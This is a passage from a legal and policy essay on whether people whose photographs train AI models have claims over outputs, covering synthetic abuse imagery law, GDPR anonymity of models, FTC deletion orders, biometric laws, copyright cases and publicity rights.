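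The judges said realistic AI images gave them "some concerns" about the limits the Supreme Court had set, but that they had no power to change them. Their ruling left in place the charges for producing, distributing and transferring the images. It also doesn't protect a developer who knowingly keeps real abuse images, which are illegal to possess regardless of what is trained on them. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered the separate question of how much each person who possessed an image owes the survivor.

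### Objections that don't depend on training data

Many objections to these images would remain even if the developer had trained on no abuse images at all.

| Objection | Who is wronged or harmed | Does it depend on abuse images in training? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used records of abuse | Survivors in those records | Yes |
| The output shows a recognisable child | That child | No |
| Offenders use outputs to groom or blackmail children | The children they target | No |
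| Synthetic images delay the search for real victims | Children who need rescuing | No |
| The output is legally obscene | No particular person | No |

Concern about investigators' workload is well founded. The US clearing house for child exploitation reports received about 4,700 involving generative AI in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. Fewer than half of the 2025 reports were actionable, but someone still had to review the rest.

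The evidence that synthetic images lead viewers to commit abuse is less clear. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research in which people who viewed abuse material more often were also more likely to seek contact with children. That could be because people who already want contact view more of it. Some older population studies found less sexual offending where pornography was more available, but those weren't controlled experiments either. In 2002, the Supreme Court rejected the arguments that virtual images lead viewers to commit abuse and that offenders could use them to groom children, and the judges in *Anderegg* considered themselves bound by that decision.

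Obscenity law doesn't require a real victim. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), a jury convicted a man of receiving obscene depictions of minors after officers found three anime images on his computer. State laws can also target what a tool does. Minnesota has banned nudification technology, with a $500,000 fine for each violation, and Elon Musk sued over the ban in July 2026 on First Amendment grounds.

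Some philosophers have suggested that synthetic material might prevent abuse by giving people an alternative, provided that no real child is involved. Ó Ciardha and colleagues object, in part, that some widely used models were trained on real abuse images. A developer could answer that objection by retraining on data without such images, but this would not remove the harms to children whom offenders target or investigators fail to find.

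## Do data protection rights reach outputs that identify nobody?

The objections to training on intimate images depended on what the images showed. Data protection law covers any information about an identifiable person, so it also applies to a snapshot at a market stall. The rights belong to the person the information is about, so Marta has them although her cousin took the photograph. The European Union's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects Marta even though she lives in Brazil, as long as the developer that trains on her photograph is established in the EU.

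The GDPR applies only to *personal data*, which it defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. All other information is *anonymous*, and the GDPR doesn't restrict its use. A training set, the model built from it and the model's outputs are different things, so one can be personal data when the others aren't.

### Applying the test to photographs and outputs

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains the test in detail in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation ends on October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

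Information can relate to a person in three ways. Its content may describe her, as a photograph does. Someone may use it to judge or influence her, as when an employer uses a car's service record to check how productive the mechanic was. Or using it may affect her, as when location data meant for planning taxi routes also shows when each driver takes a break.

A person is identifiable, even without a name, if somebody can tell her apart from others by means they are reasonably likely to use. In one of the EDPB's examples, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, so that combination identifies him. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero.

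Marta's photograph shows her face, so it is personal data while it is in a training set. The developer therefore needs a legal ground for collecting, storing and training on it.

A generated picture of an invented fruit seller, by contrast, doesn't describe Marta, and nobody uses it to judge her. The EDPB counts a picture's effect on a person only if there is a concrete possibility that someone will treat her differently from other people as a result. A stock photo model may lose work to generated pictures, but a customer who buys them isn't singling her out. The three links don't include where the information came from, so the picture doesn't relate to Marta in the legal sense just because her photograph helped to make it.

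Conversely, an output can be personal data about someone who was never in the training set. If a chatbot tells an insurer that Marta probably has back trouble, that is information about her, even if it is false.

### A leave-one-out test in the law

The draft guidelines also contain a test similar to the leave-one-out test. Suppose someone uses a supposedly anonymous product, such as a table of statistics or an AI model, to infer something about John Smith. If nobody can trace how the inference was made, the EDPB suggests checking whether it came from his data by producing a second version of the product from the same dataset without his records. If the inference works equally well with both versions, it comes from knowledge about people in general, not from his data.

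Attribution decay could therefore help a developer. If a model would give the same answer about Marta's back without training on her health records, that answer doesn't show that the model contains her personal data.

But Marta wouldn't gain rights over an output just because her photograph had a large influence on it. Removing the photograph might change the invented fruit seller a great deal, but still nobody could learn anything about Marta from the picture. Under the guidelines, the inference must depend on her data, concern a particular identifiable person, and be liable to affect that person's rights and interests. Researchers usually measure how much a picture changes, while the legal comparison is about what someone can learn about Marta.

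### When is a model anonymous?

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic her voice. Any other model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the weights, or obtain such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

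Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* showed that Stable Diffusion can reproduce photographs of recognisable people, though it rarely does. A model like this would probably fail the test because of the risk to the people in those photographs.

One memorized face might bring a whole model under the GDPR. The draft guidelines apply the GDPR to the whole of a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data, unless the holder treats the parts separately, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that with a model's weights. But Marta's rights of access and deletion would cover only information about her, so she couldn't use a stranger's memorized photograph to have her own removed.

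The developer has to provide the evidence. The EDPB suggests that regulators look at:

- how the developer chose its sources, and whether it filtered out personal data before training
- whether it used methods that limit what a model retains, such as differential privacy
- how the model held up against known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make it repeat training data
- records of risk assessments, audits and the ratio of training data to weights, since a model with many weights and little data has more room to retain individual examples

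None of these is decisive. Passing a test shows only that the model resists that attack, and output filters don't stop someone who has the weights. A model that anyone can download also needs more testing than one that only a company's employees can use. If a regulator still can't confirm that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. This duty helps Marta, who could never run such tests on a commercial model herself.

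### If the training was illegal

The Irish regulator also asked whether illegal training makes it illegal to use the finished model. The EDPB considered three situations.

| Situation | Does the illegal training affect later use? |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data, and its developer uses it | It may. Regulators decide case by case, and the illegal training can count against the developer's legal ground for using the model |
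| The model retains personal data, and another company uses it | It may. Regulators consider whether that company checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | It should not, provided that running the model involves no personal data |

The last row matters most for outputs that show nobody. A developer could scrape Marta's photograph illegally, train a model from which nobody can recover anything about her, and then sell the pictures it generates without owing her anything further under the GDPR. The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, and running an anonymous model by definition uses none of hers. The regulation has no general rule that a company must give up whatever it built by breaking the law, so it doesn't adopt the moral principle that wrongdoers shouldn't profit from their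 wrongs.

The developer still can't just declare the model anonymous, because regulators will want evidence. The board says that regulators also keep their powers over the original training, even when the model is anonymous. They can fine the developer or order it to erase the illegally used data and, if that is proportionate, the model itself. A regulator could therefore, in principle, order a developer to destroy an anonymous model because of how it was trained. Such an order would probably be hard to defend, since proportionality depends partly on the risk to data subjects, and an anonymous model poses very little risk to them.

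### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection had taken a simpler position in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), concluding that language models never store personal data. On this view, people have rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not over the model itself, and a company does nothing wrong merely by using a model that someone else trained illegally.

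Part of the authority's argument concerns how language models represent text. A name such as "Mia Müller" is split into fragments like "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only how such fragments tend to go together. The authority argues that a fragment such as "ller" doesn't identify anyone, unlike a vehicle identification number, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as potentially personal data because it identifies a particular car and so, indirectly, its owner.

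This proves too little. A letter on a hard disk points to nobody either, but a file made up of letters can contain Mia Müller's address. What matters is whether someone can get the address back out. The EDPB accordingly treats information as personal even if it is encoded in a way that hides its connection to a person, and adds that this is particularly true of a model's weights. (Copyright courts face a similar question about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on.)

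Hamburg's other, stronger argument is that the law considers only the means of identifying someone that people are reasonably likely to use, and extracting training data can take expertise, money and possibly illegal methods. An attacker also needs the training data to check whether the model has repeated a real text or made one up. But Mia Müller would recognise her own address without seeing the training data, and the EDPB points out that users sometimes obtain personal data by accident. The cost of attacks is also falling, and in its 2026 draft guidelines the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce it further.

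The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a view between these two. It treats the prompt as what makes identification possible, so one must ask for each application whether anyone is likely to use such a prompt. This seems right to the extent that a model can retain one person's data and nothing about another's. It would also mean that a company could safely use a model in a narrow tool even if the same model would raise problems as a public chatbot.

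Hamburg and the EDPB agree that Marta has no rights over the picture of the invented fruit seller if nobody can recover anything about her from the model. In this case, they disagree only about who has to prove that nothing can be recovered.

### Whose means of identification count?

Whether data identifies someone can depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in *pseudonymised* form, with codes in place of names, but had not told the people who wrote them that it would.

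According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone. It may be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. But the Single Resolution Board had to inform the people who commented when it collected their comments, and it could identify them then, so it made no difference whether Deloitte, the recipient, could.

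The ruling suggests that the same model can be anonymous for some people and not for others. A developer with the weights and the training set may be able to recover a photograph that a business customer limited to prompts could not. If the developer publishes the weights, however, it has to consider what anyone who downloads them could do. By the Court's reasoning, a developer that scrapes personal data also can't avoid informing people by arguing that its finished model will be anonymous, because the duty arises when it collects their data.

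The Court also held that an opinion always relates to the person who expresses it. A restaurant review is therefore information about its author as well as the restaurant, so much online writing falls within the GDPR if its author is identifiable. But it doesn't follow that a generated review relates to everyone whose reviews the model was trained on, because it doesn't express any of their opinions.

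In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of reforms, the Digital Omnibus, that would write part of this approach into the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person itself, even if someone else could. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor objected that this would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and go beyond the Court's rulings, as LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes* (2026) reports. Ten days later, a draft circulating among the member states had dropped the change, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026).

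EU member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data, adds rules on pseudonymisation and aims to make AI training easier. The member states must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current law remains in force. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), condemned the position for creating "massive loopholes for AI". For Marta, easier training would matter more than a new definition, because nearly all her rights concern the training.

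### What a data subject can still do

Developers that scrape the web usually rely on *legitimate interest*, which allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a lawful aim, it needs the data to achieve that aim, and people's interests and rights don't outweigh the aim. That balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB wants regulators to consider where the data appeared, what privacy settings the site offered and whether people even know that their data is online. Much the same facts matter for contextual integrity, and they favour Marta, who didn't post the photograph.

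When a company relies on this ground, people have a right to object. The company must then stop using their data unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. An objection is most useful before training, so the board suggests that developers wait between collecting data and using it, or keep a list of people who have opted out.

Marta could have a right to object but not learn in time, or ever, that she has a reason to use it. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a developer may not have to notify people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as it often would with billions of pictures.

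She can also ask for her data to be erased if the developer used it illegally. Erasing it from a training set is straightforward, but Velli (2024) warns that erasing it from a model trained on it may be technically complex. If the model has memorized her photograph, she has a case for making the developer retrain the model or otherwise remove the photograph. If the model has only learned a little about fruit stalls from the photograph, it contains none of her personal data to erase.

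Marta can complain to a regulator about how the developer collected her photograph, whatever the model generates. She could also sue for compensation, but the Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that claimants must show that a breach of the GDPR caused them some damage.

A case against Meta shows how hard it can be to stop training in advance. In spring 2025 Meta announced that it would train AI on the public posts of its adult users in the EU. A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sought an urgent injunction, and on May 23 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective. It also gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or make them private.

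The ruling came in preliminary proceedings, so it doesn't settle the issue for Europe. Its reasoning also applies better to account holders than to other people in the pictures they post. If Marta's photograph is on her cousin's Facebook page, only the cousin can make the post private.

### Destroying the model in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, but its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has sometimes imposed a harsher remedy. Everalbum ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition, used their photographs to develop its own face recognition software, and kept pictures it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photographs and any models or algorithms it had developed, even partly,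 from users' biometric data.

Nobody had to show that those models could reproduce a user's face, or that any one person's photographs had improved them. Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the purpose was to make the company forfeit "the fruits of its deception." Under the EDPB's approach, by contrast, the company could have kept using its software if it had proved that the software was anonymous, unless a regulator found destroying it proportionate.

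The FTC has since used the remedy in other cases. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its in-store face recognition system, along with the algorithms it had built from them.

These orders came from settlements, so they are weak evidence of what a court would impose on a company that contested the case. They also depend on the FTC choosing to act, since individuals can't bring such a case. Everalbum had broken promises to its own customers, but a developer that scrapes a family blog has made no promise to Marta. The remedy is also easier to accept for a small company's face recognition software than for a model trained on billions of pictures. If one wrongly obtained photograph were enough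 to require deleting a model, almost every large image generator would have to be deleted.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written permission before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry or a *voiceprint*, a set of measurements that identifies a voice. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving further harm. In 2024 the state limited each person to one such payment from a company for repeated collection by the same method.

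Two Illinois residents tested how the law applies to training data by suing IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. IBM had released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million Flickr photographs with measurements of the faces in them, and Microsoft and Amazon had downloaded it. In October 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois. That requirement is a serious obstacle for claims about training, which can happen anywhere.

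The people in the pictures did better in a suit against Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of photographs to build a face search engine for the police and other customers. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gives the class 23 percent of the company, a stake then valued at about $52 million. Class members didn't have to show that their own photographs had improved the search engine.

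Developers of image generators may escape the Illinois law more easily than Clearview. The law excludes photographs, and a diffusion model can train on a picture of Marta without anyone measuring her face. Developers of voice generators are at greater risk, because many of these systems first turn each speaker's recordings into a list of numbers that captures how that person sounds. If a court treats that list as a voiceprint, the developer broke the law by making it without permission, even if the finished product speaks only in invented voices.

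## Do copyright and likeness rights reach outputs that copy nobody?

Data protection and biometric laws mostly regulate what a developer does with people's data. Copyright and likeness rights apply directly to what someone publishes or sells, so they look more promising for a claim on an output. But they belong to different people. Marta's cousin owns the copyright in the picture of the fruit stall because he or she took it, while Marta has the right to control commercial uses of her likeness because she is the person shown.

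An output can violate copyright without violating likeness rights, and vice versa. *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms* (Geddes, 2024) explains that a photographer can stop others from copying the angle, lighting and composition of a picture of a dog, but not from photographing the same dog. Marta's face likewise isn't one of her cousin's creative choices, so if a model puts her face into an entirely new scene, she may have a claim while her cousin has none. The cousin may be the only one with a claim if the model copies the photo's composition but gives the seller a stranger's face.

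### When is an output too similar?

To win a US copyright claim over an output, the copyright owner must show that the output copies from the original and is *substantially similar* to the original's protected parts. Courts have relied on this requirement since the mid-nineteenth century, according to *The New Art Forgers* (Geddes, 2026). Some judges ask whether ordinary observers would overlook the differences unless they were looking for them. Others break the original into its elements, discard those that copyright doesn't protect, and compare the rest with the output.

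In the cousin's photograph, a woman, a stall and a pile of mangoes are subject matter that anyone may use. Copyright might protect only the low angle and the way the light comes through the awning. A typical generated fruit stall shares only the subject matter, so it doesn't infringe.

Copyright usually doesn't protect style either. One court wrote that any artist may paint three women in the Cubist manner without infringing Picasso's copyright in his own painting of three women. The legal scholar Sobel argues that copyright can protect the combination of choices that make up a style, even across several works. That argument could help an illustrator with a distinctive style, but it is unlikely to help someone who takes family snapshots.

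### Is every output a derivative work?

Copyright owners also control *derivative works*, such as translations and film adaptations. In two California cases, artists and authors argued that every output of a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. If that were right, the cousin would have a claim even on a picture of a bicycle pump.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists argued that Stable Diffusion is "a 21st-century collage tool" that makes every picture from copies of copyrighted images. Judge William Orrick rejected the argument in an order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Orrick rejects “21st century collage tool” theory of Sarah Anderson’s lawsuit* (2023). He found it implausible that every training image was copyrighted, or that every output relied on copyrighted images. He also doubted that a narrower version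 could succeed without similarity between an output and an original. The artists had admitted that outputs were unlikely to look like the training images.

Three weeks later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023), Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court dismissed a similar claim about Meta's language model Llama. The authors suing Meta argued that they didn't need to show similarity because Meta had copied their books in full for training. They relied on a case about songs performed in a bar without a license, in which the court hadn't compared the songs. Chhabria pointed out that the evidence in that case already showed that the performers had played those songs. With Llama, the authors still had to show that an output contained part of one of their books.

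The authors also sued for unjust enrichment, the ground that Henrietta Lacks's estate used. Chhabria dismissed this claim because federal copyright law overrides state claims that protect the same rights. Orrick later did the same in *Andersen*, but he let the artists try once more to state a claim that didn't depend on their works.

| What the plaintiffs say infringes | *Andersen v. Stability AI* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
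|---|---|---|
| Copying works to train the model | Claim against Stability AI went ahead in 2023 | Meta won in 2025, on the evidence in this case |
| The model itself | Claim went ahead in 2024 | Judge dismissed the claim in 2023 |
| Every output, whatever it looks like | Judge dismissed the claim in 2023 | Judge dismissed the claim in 2023 |

Whitford (2026) reports in *US judges stay true to ‘substantial similarity’ test* that American judges still required plausible claims of substantial similarity in May 2026.

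Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose replacing the requirement with a rule that an output infringes a work if the model could not have generated the output without that work in its training data. This resembles the leave-one-out test but is harder to meet. Removing the cousin's photograph might change the picture that the model generates from a particular prompt and noise, but the model might still generate the original picture from different noise. Few outputs of a large model would probably infringe any work under this rule. The rule would also share a weakness of the but-for test, because a developer could make each work dispensable by collecting more works like it.

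### Does the model contain copies?

A model that contains copies of its training data might itself infringe, regardless of what it generates. Judge Chhabria called it "nonsensical" to treat Llama as an adaptation of the authors' books. But in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Judge Orrick let a similar claim about Stable Diffusion proceed after the artists added evidence that the model could reproduce some training images. He thought a model could contain a work even if the work was stored as mathematical representations.

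The artists also quoted Stability AI's chief executive, who had said that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. That can't be literally true, because the English part of LAION-5B alone lists 2.32 billion pictures, and two gigabytes would leave less than one byte for each, which is less than it takes to store a single letter. The model must have retained some images in much more detail than others.

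European courts reached opposite results within a week of each other. In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI but withdrew its claim about training because it couldn't show that the copying had happened in the UK. Stability AI had also blocked the prompts that produced infringing outputs, according to Farmaki (2025). The remaining question was whether Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that the company had brought into the country. On November 4, 2025, Justice Joanna Smith ruled that it wasn't. She wrote that the weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

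On November 11, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, even though these existed only as numerical values spread across the weights, and that OpenAI was also responsible for the outputs. The judgment wasn't final when the court issued it.

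These results conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA could show particular songs coming out of the model, while the London case was about whether the model as a whole was an infringing copy. Geddes's 2024 essay suggests that under US law a model is a copy of every work it can generate, a rule that fits much of the evidence. By that standard, Stable Diffusion would be a copy of the 109 images that researchers recovered from it for *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, but not of the cousin's photograph unless it had memorized that too.

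Getty's appeal could matter more for pictures that copy nobody. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty argues an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. UK law also covers an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, so Getty could win because of how Stability AI made the model, whatever the model contains. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that reasonable lawyers could disagree about the point. The case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, copyright owners could act against those who knowingly import or sell such a model, but they still wouldn't own the pictures it generates.

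In *Like Company v. Google*, a case before the EU's Court of Justice, a Hungarian news publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised its article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about both the chatbot's answer and its training. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the Court suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers. The Court doesn't have to follow its adviser, and in any case this part of the dispute concerns answers that reproduce someone's article.

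### Can outputs that copy nothing count against the developer?

An output that copies nothing can still matter in a US case about training. Developers copy works to train on them, and usually defend this as *fair use*, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh several factors, including harm to the market for the original.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Meta's Llama model reproduced no more than 50 words from any of them, even when experts tried to make it repeat more. But Judge Chhabria thought training could still harm authors through *market dilution*. People could use a model to generate countless romance novels or biographies of Lyndon Johnson, and some readers would buy those instead of the books the model had trained on. He expected little effect on Agatha Christie's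 sales but worried that promising lesser-known writers might never get noticed.

To measure this harm, Chhabria would compare the actual market with one in which language models exist but haven't been trained on copyrighted books. This is like a leave-one-out test that removes a whole group of works, so attribution decay for single books doesn't rebut the claim of harm. A developer could still argue that a model trained only on other material would flood the market just as badly. Chhabria doubted this for books, because training on them improves a model's ability to write long texts. The argument has more support for pictures, since the *Opt-In Art* experiment produced good imitations of painters with a model trained on almost no art.

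The authors lost anyway because they had presented no evidence of dilution. Chhabria stressed that his ruling didn't make Meta's training lawful in general, and predicted that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win. Those plaintiffs would still be suing over the copies made for training. The generated novels would be evidence of harm, but selling one wouldn't in itself infringe copyright. He also expected that companies that lost would often have to pay for a licence rather than give up the model.

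An appeals court has since ruled against a developer whose product didn't reproduce its training material in its answers. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, but the tool answered questions with passages from court opinions. In September 2026 the court upheld the finding of infringement, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). Ross's tool wasn't generative AI, though, and it competed directly with Westlaw.

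The U.S. Copyright Office also accepts the idea of market dilution. In a 2026 article, Geddes criticises both the Office and Chhabria for moving towards a standard Geddes calls *substitutive similarity*, under which a work could infringe because it competes with another, even if the two share no protected expression. Geddes fears that human authors would suffer too, since any new work "similar enough" to an older one would become risky. Geddes also accuses Chhabria of merging two separate questions, whether a work is too similar and whether a use harms the market, out of a wish to correct a perceived injustice.

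The warning about human authors seems overstated. Chhabria discussed dilution when assessing Meta's fair-use defence for copying whole books. A novelist who writes a rival romance without copying anything doesn't need a defence, however many sales the older book loses. Geddes acknowledges this context but thinks the reasoning would effectively create a new standard for infringement.

A better objection is that copyright normally allows competition from works that copy nothing protected. Chhabria replies that Llama competes with the books partly because it learned from their expression. Judge William Alsup, who ruled two days earlier in a similar lawsuit against Anthropic, saw this as no different from teaching schoolchildren to write. The judges disagree about whether learning from protected expression makes competition unfair when none of that expression appears in the output.

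As an alternative, Geddes wants Congress to require developers to disclose copyrighted training data in the metadata of each output. This would be useful for a picture in an identifiable artist's style. For an ordinary picture from a large model, the list might include millions of works, and any shorter list would depend on attribution methods that often give conflicting results. The disclosure would also credit the cousin rather than Marta.

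### How far does a person's identity extend?

Under US state law, the *right of publicity* lets people control commercial uses of their identity. Mundy-Jackson, in *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, dates its formal recognition to a 1953 dispute between two chewing gum companies over pictures of baseball players. Lawyers usually treat it as a property right, which people can license or sign away. Contestants on *America's Got Talent*, for example, permanently give up their publicity rights, including for media not yet invented.

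Likeness rights can cover an output that doesn't clearly show the person. In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (1974), a cigarette advertisement used an altered photograph of a racing car. Viewers couldn't make out the driver's face, but some recognised him from the car's unusual markings. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit let him sue.

Bette Midler's case went further because the advertisement used none of her recordings. Ford's advertising agency wanted her to sing one of her hits in a car commercial. When she declined, the agency, which had a licence for the song, hired one of her former backing singers to sound as much like her as possible. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product can violate the singer's rights.

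In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the same court considered an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery turning letters on a game show set. The court held that the robot wasn't a likeness of Vanna White, the hostess of *Wheel of Fortune*, under California's statute. But it allowed her claim under the state's broader common law, because the details together left little doubt whom Samsung meant. Judge Alex Kozinski objected that this came close to giving celebrities control over anything that reminds people of them.

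Even on this broad view, the audience has to recognise somebody. If a generated advertisement shows a stranger with Marta's tattoo and hand-painted sign, she could compare herself to the racing driver. *Midler* would be harder to rely on because it protects well-known voices. If the picture evokes nobody, none of these cases helps her, even if her photograph greatly influenced it.

Orrick dismissed the publicity claims in *Andersen* in 2023, so five of the artists instead accused Midjourney of *false endorsement*, which means misleading customers into thinking that someone supports a product. Midjourney's chief executive had posted a list of 4,700 artists whose styles its generator could produce, and its showcase included pictures made with the artists' names. Orrick let the claim proceed in 2024. The claim depends on Midjourney's use of the names in its promotion, so the artists could make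 much the same complaint even if the generator had learned their styles from other people's imitations of their work.

### Voice actors and their clones

In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), the court treated voice clones very differently from the training behind them. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr. They say the buyers, who turned out to work for the AI company Lovo, promised to use the recordings only for research or test scripts. Lovo then sold clones of the actors' voices under invented names.

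In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let several claims about the clones proceed. New York's Civil Rights Law prohibits using someone's voice for trade or advertising without written consent, and the judge accepted that the law can cover a digital clone. Lehrman and Sage, unlike Midler, didn't need to be famous. Claims under consumer protection law also survived. But the judge dismissed the claim that the clones infringed copyright, because copyright in a sound recording doesn't extend to new recordings that merely imitate it.

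The copyright claim about training also failed at this stage because the actors hadn't adequately explained how training infringed their rights, but their contract claims survived. If Lovo had used the recordings only to improve an invented voice that sounded like neither actor, they would have had no claim under the Civil Rights Law, but a promise to use the recordings only for research would still have given them some protection. Marta has no such contract with the developer that scraped her photograph.

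### What digital-replica laws require

Newer laws target *digital replicas*, which are realistic computer-generated imitations of a person. These laws protect more people against more uses than older laws do, but the person must still be recognisable.

| Law or bill | What the output must contain |
|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | For voices, a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual" |
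| California's laws on performers' replicas (2024) | A highly realistic voice or visual likeness that is "readily identifiable" as the person's |
| NO FAKES bill in the US Congress (2025 version) | Much the same as in California |
| Danish government proposal (2025) | A realistic imitation of someone's appearance, voice or other personal characteristics |

The ELVIS Act also applies to tools, but only those whose main purpose or function is to produce particular people's likenesses or voices without permission. A voice-cloning app might qualify, but a general image generator trained on Marta's photograph would not.

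A recognisability test is practical because a judge can apply it by looking at the output, without knowing what was in the training data. It also protects people such as the Brazilian schoolgirls, whose pictures entered the tool through a user's prompt. A law based on influence from training data would exclude them and cover people nobody could recognise in the picture.

### What an unrecognisable person could still claim

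Marta's position would improve slightly if the photograph were a selfie, because she would then own the copyright. *ARTificial* (2024) points out that almost anyone who posts pictures online is potentially a copyright owner, but lawsuits are expensive and favour the wealthy. Marta wouldn't need to register a photograph first published in Brazil to sue in the United States over its copying for training, but without timely registration she couldn't claim the fixed sums that make many US copyright cases worth bringing. She would have to prove a loss, or profits due to the infringement. Arguing market dilution wouldn't help either, since she wasn't selling her selfies. A stock photographer whose pictures of fruit stalls compete with generated ones would have a much better case.

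Marta could also argue that training itself uses her likeness. California's statute prohibits knowingly using someone's photograph "on or in products" without consent, and sets minimum damages of $750, so it also protects people who aren't celebrities. The person must be identifiable in the photograph, and Marta is easy to recognize in the one the developer copied. But a model that hasn't memorized her photograph doesn't contain it, and a developer that scrapes billions of pictures can deny knowing it used hers.

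Copyright law creates a further obstacle. In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), two former college basketball players tried to use their publicity rights to stop a company from selling photographs of them. The Ninth Circuit ruled that federal copyright law overrode their claim because they were trying to control distribution of the photographs, not the use of their likenesses in advertising or on merchandise. A developer could argue that Marta's objection to training is likewise an attempt to control what happens to a photograph, which is up to her cousin.

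Brazilian law gives people in photographs more protection. A rule adopted by the Superior Court of Justice in 2009 lets people claim compensation, without proving harm, when a company publishes their image for commercial purposes without permission. The rule would help Marta if the model generated an advertisement with her face in it, but not if it generated a picture of an invented fruit seller, because a company using that picture wouldn't be publishing her image.

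## What could technical attribution prove in court?

Marta's best legal claims are about how a developer obtained and used her photograph, not about the pictures its model generates. Even for those claims, she has to prove that the developer trained on her photograph. A claim about the outputs would need further evidence, which is harder to get.

| What Marta might have to prove | Best evidence | How it can fail |
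|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on her photograph | Download and training records | The records may be missing, or may list only links |
| The photograph changed the model | A second training run without it | A large model costs too much to retrain, and similar pictures have similar effects |
| The photograph changed this output | The same prompt and noise in both models | The difference may be no larger than the random variation between training runs |
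| The change is worth a certain sum | Licence fees, or sales with and without a whole group's data | Her own share may be close to zero, or depend on the rule for dividing the total |

A complaint about training requires little more than proof that the developer used the photograph, but Marta might need all four to demand a share of what one picture earned.

### Was the photograph in the training data?

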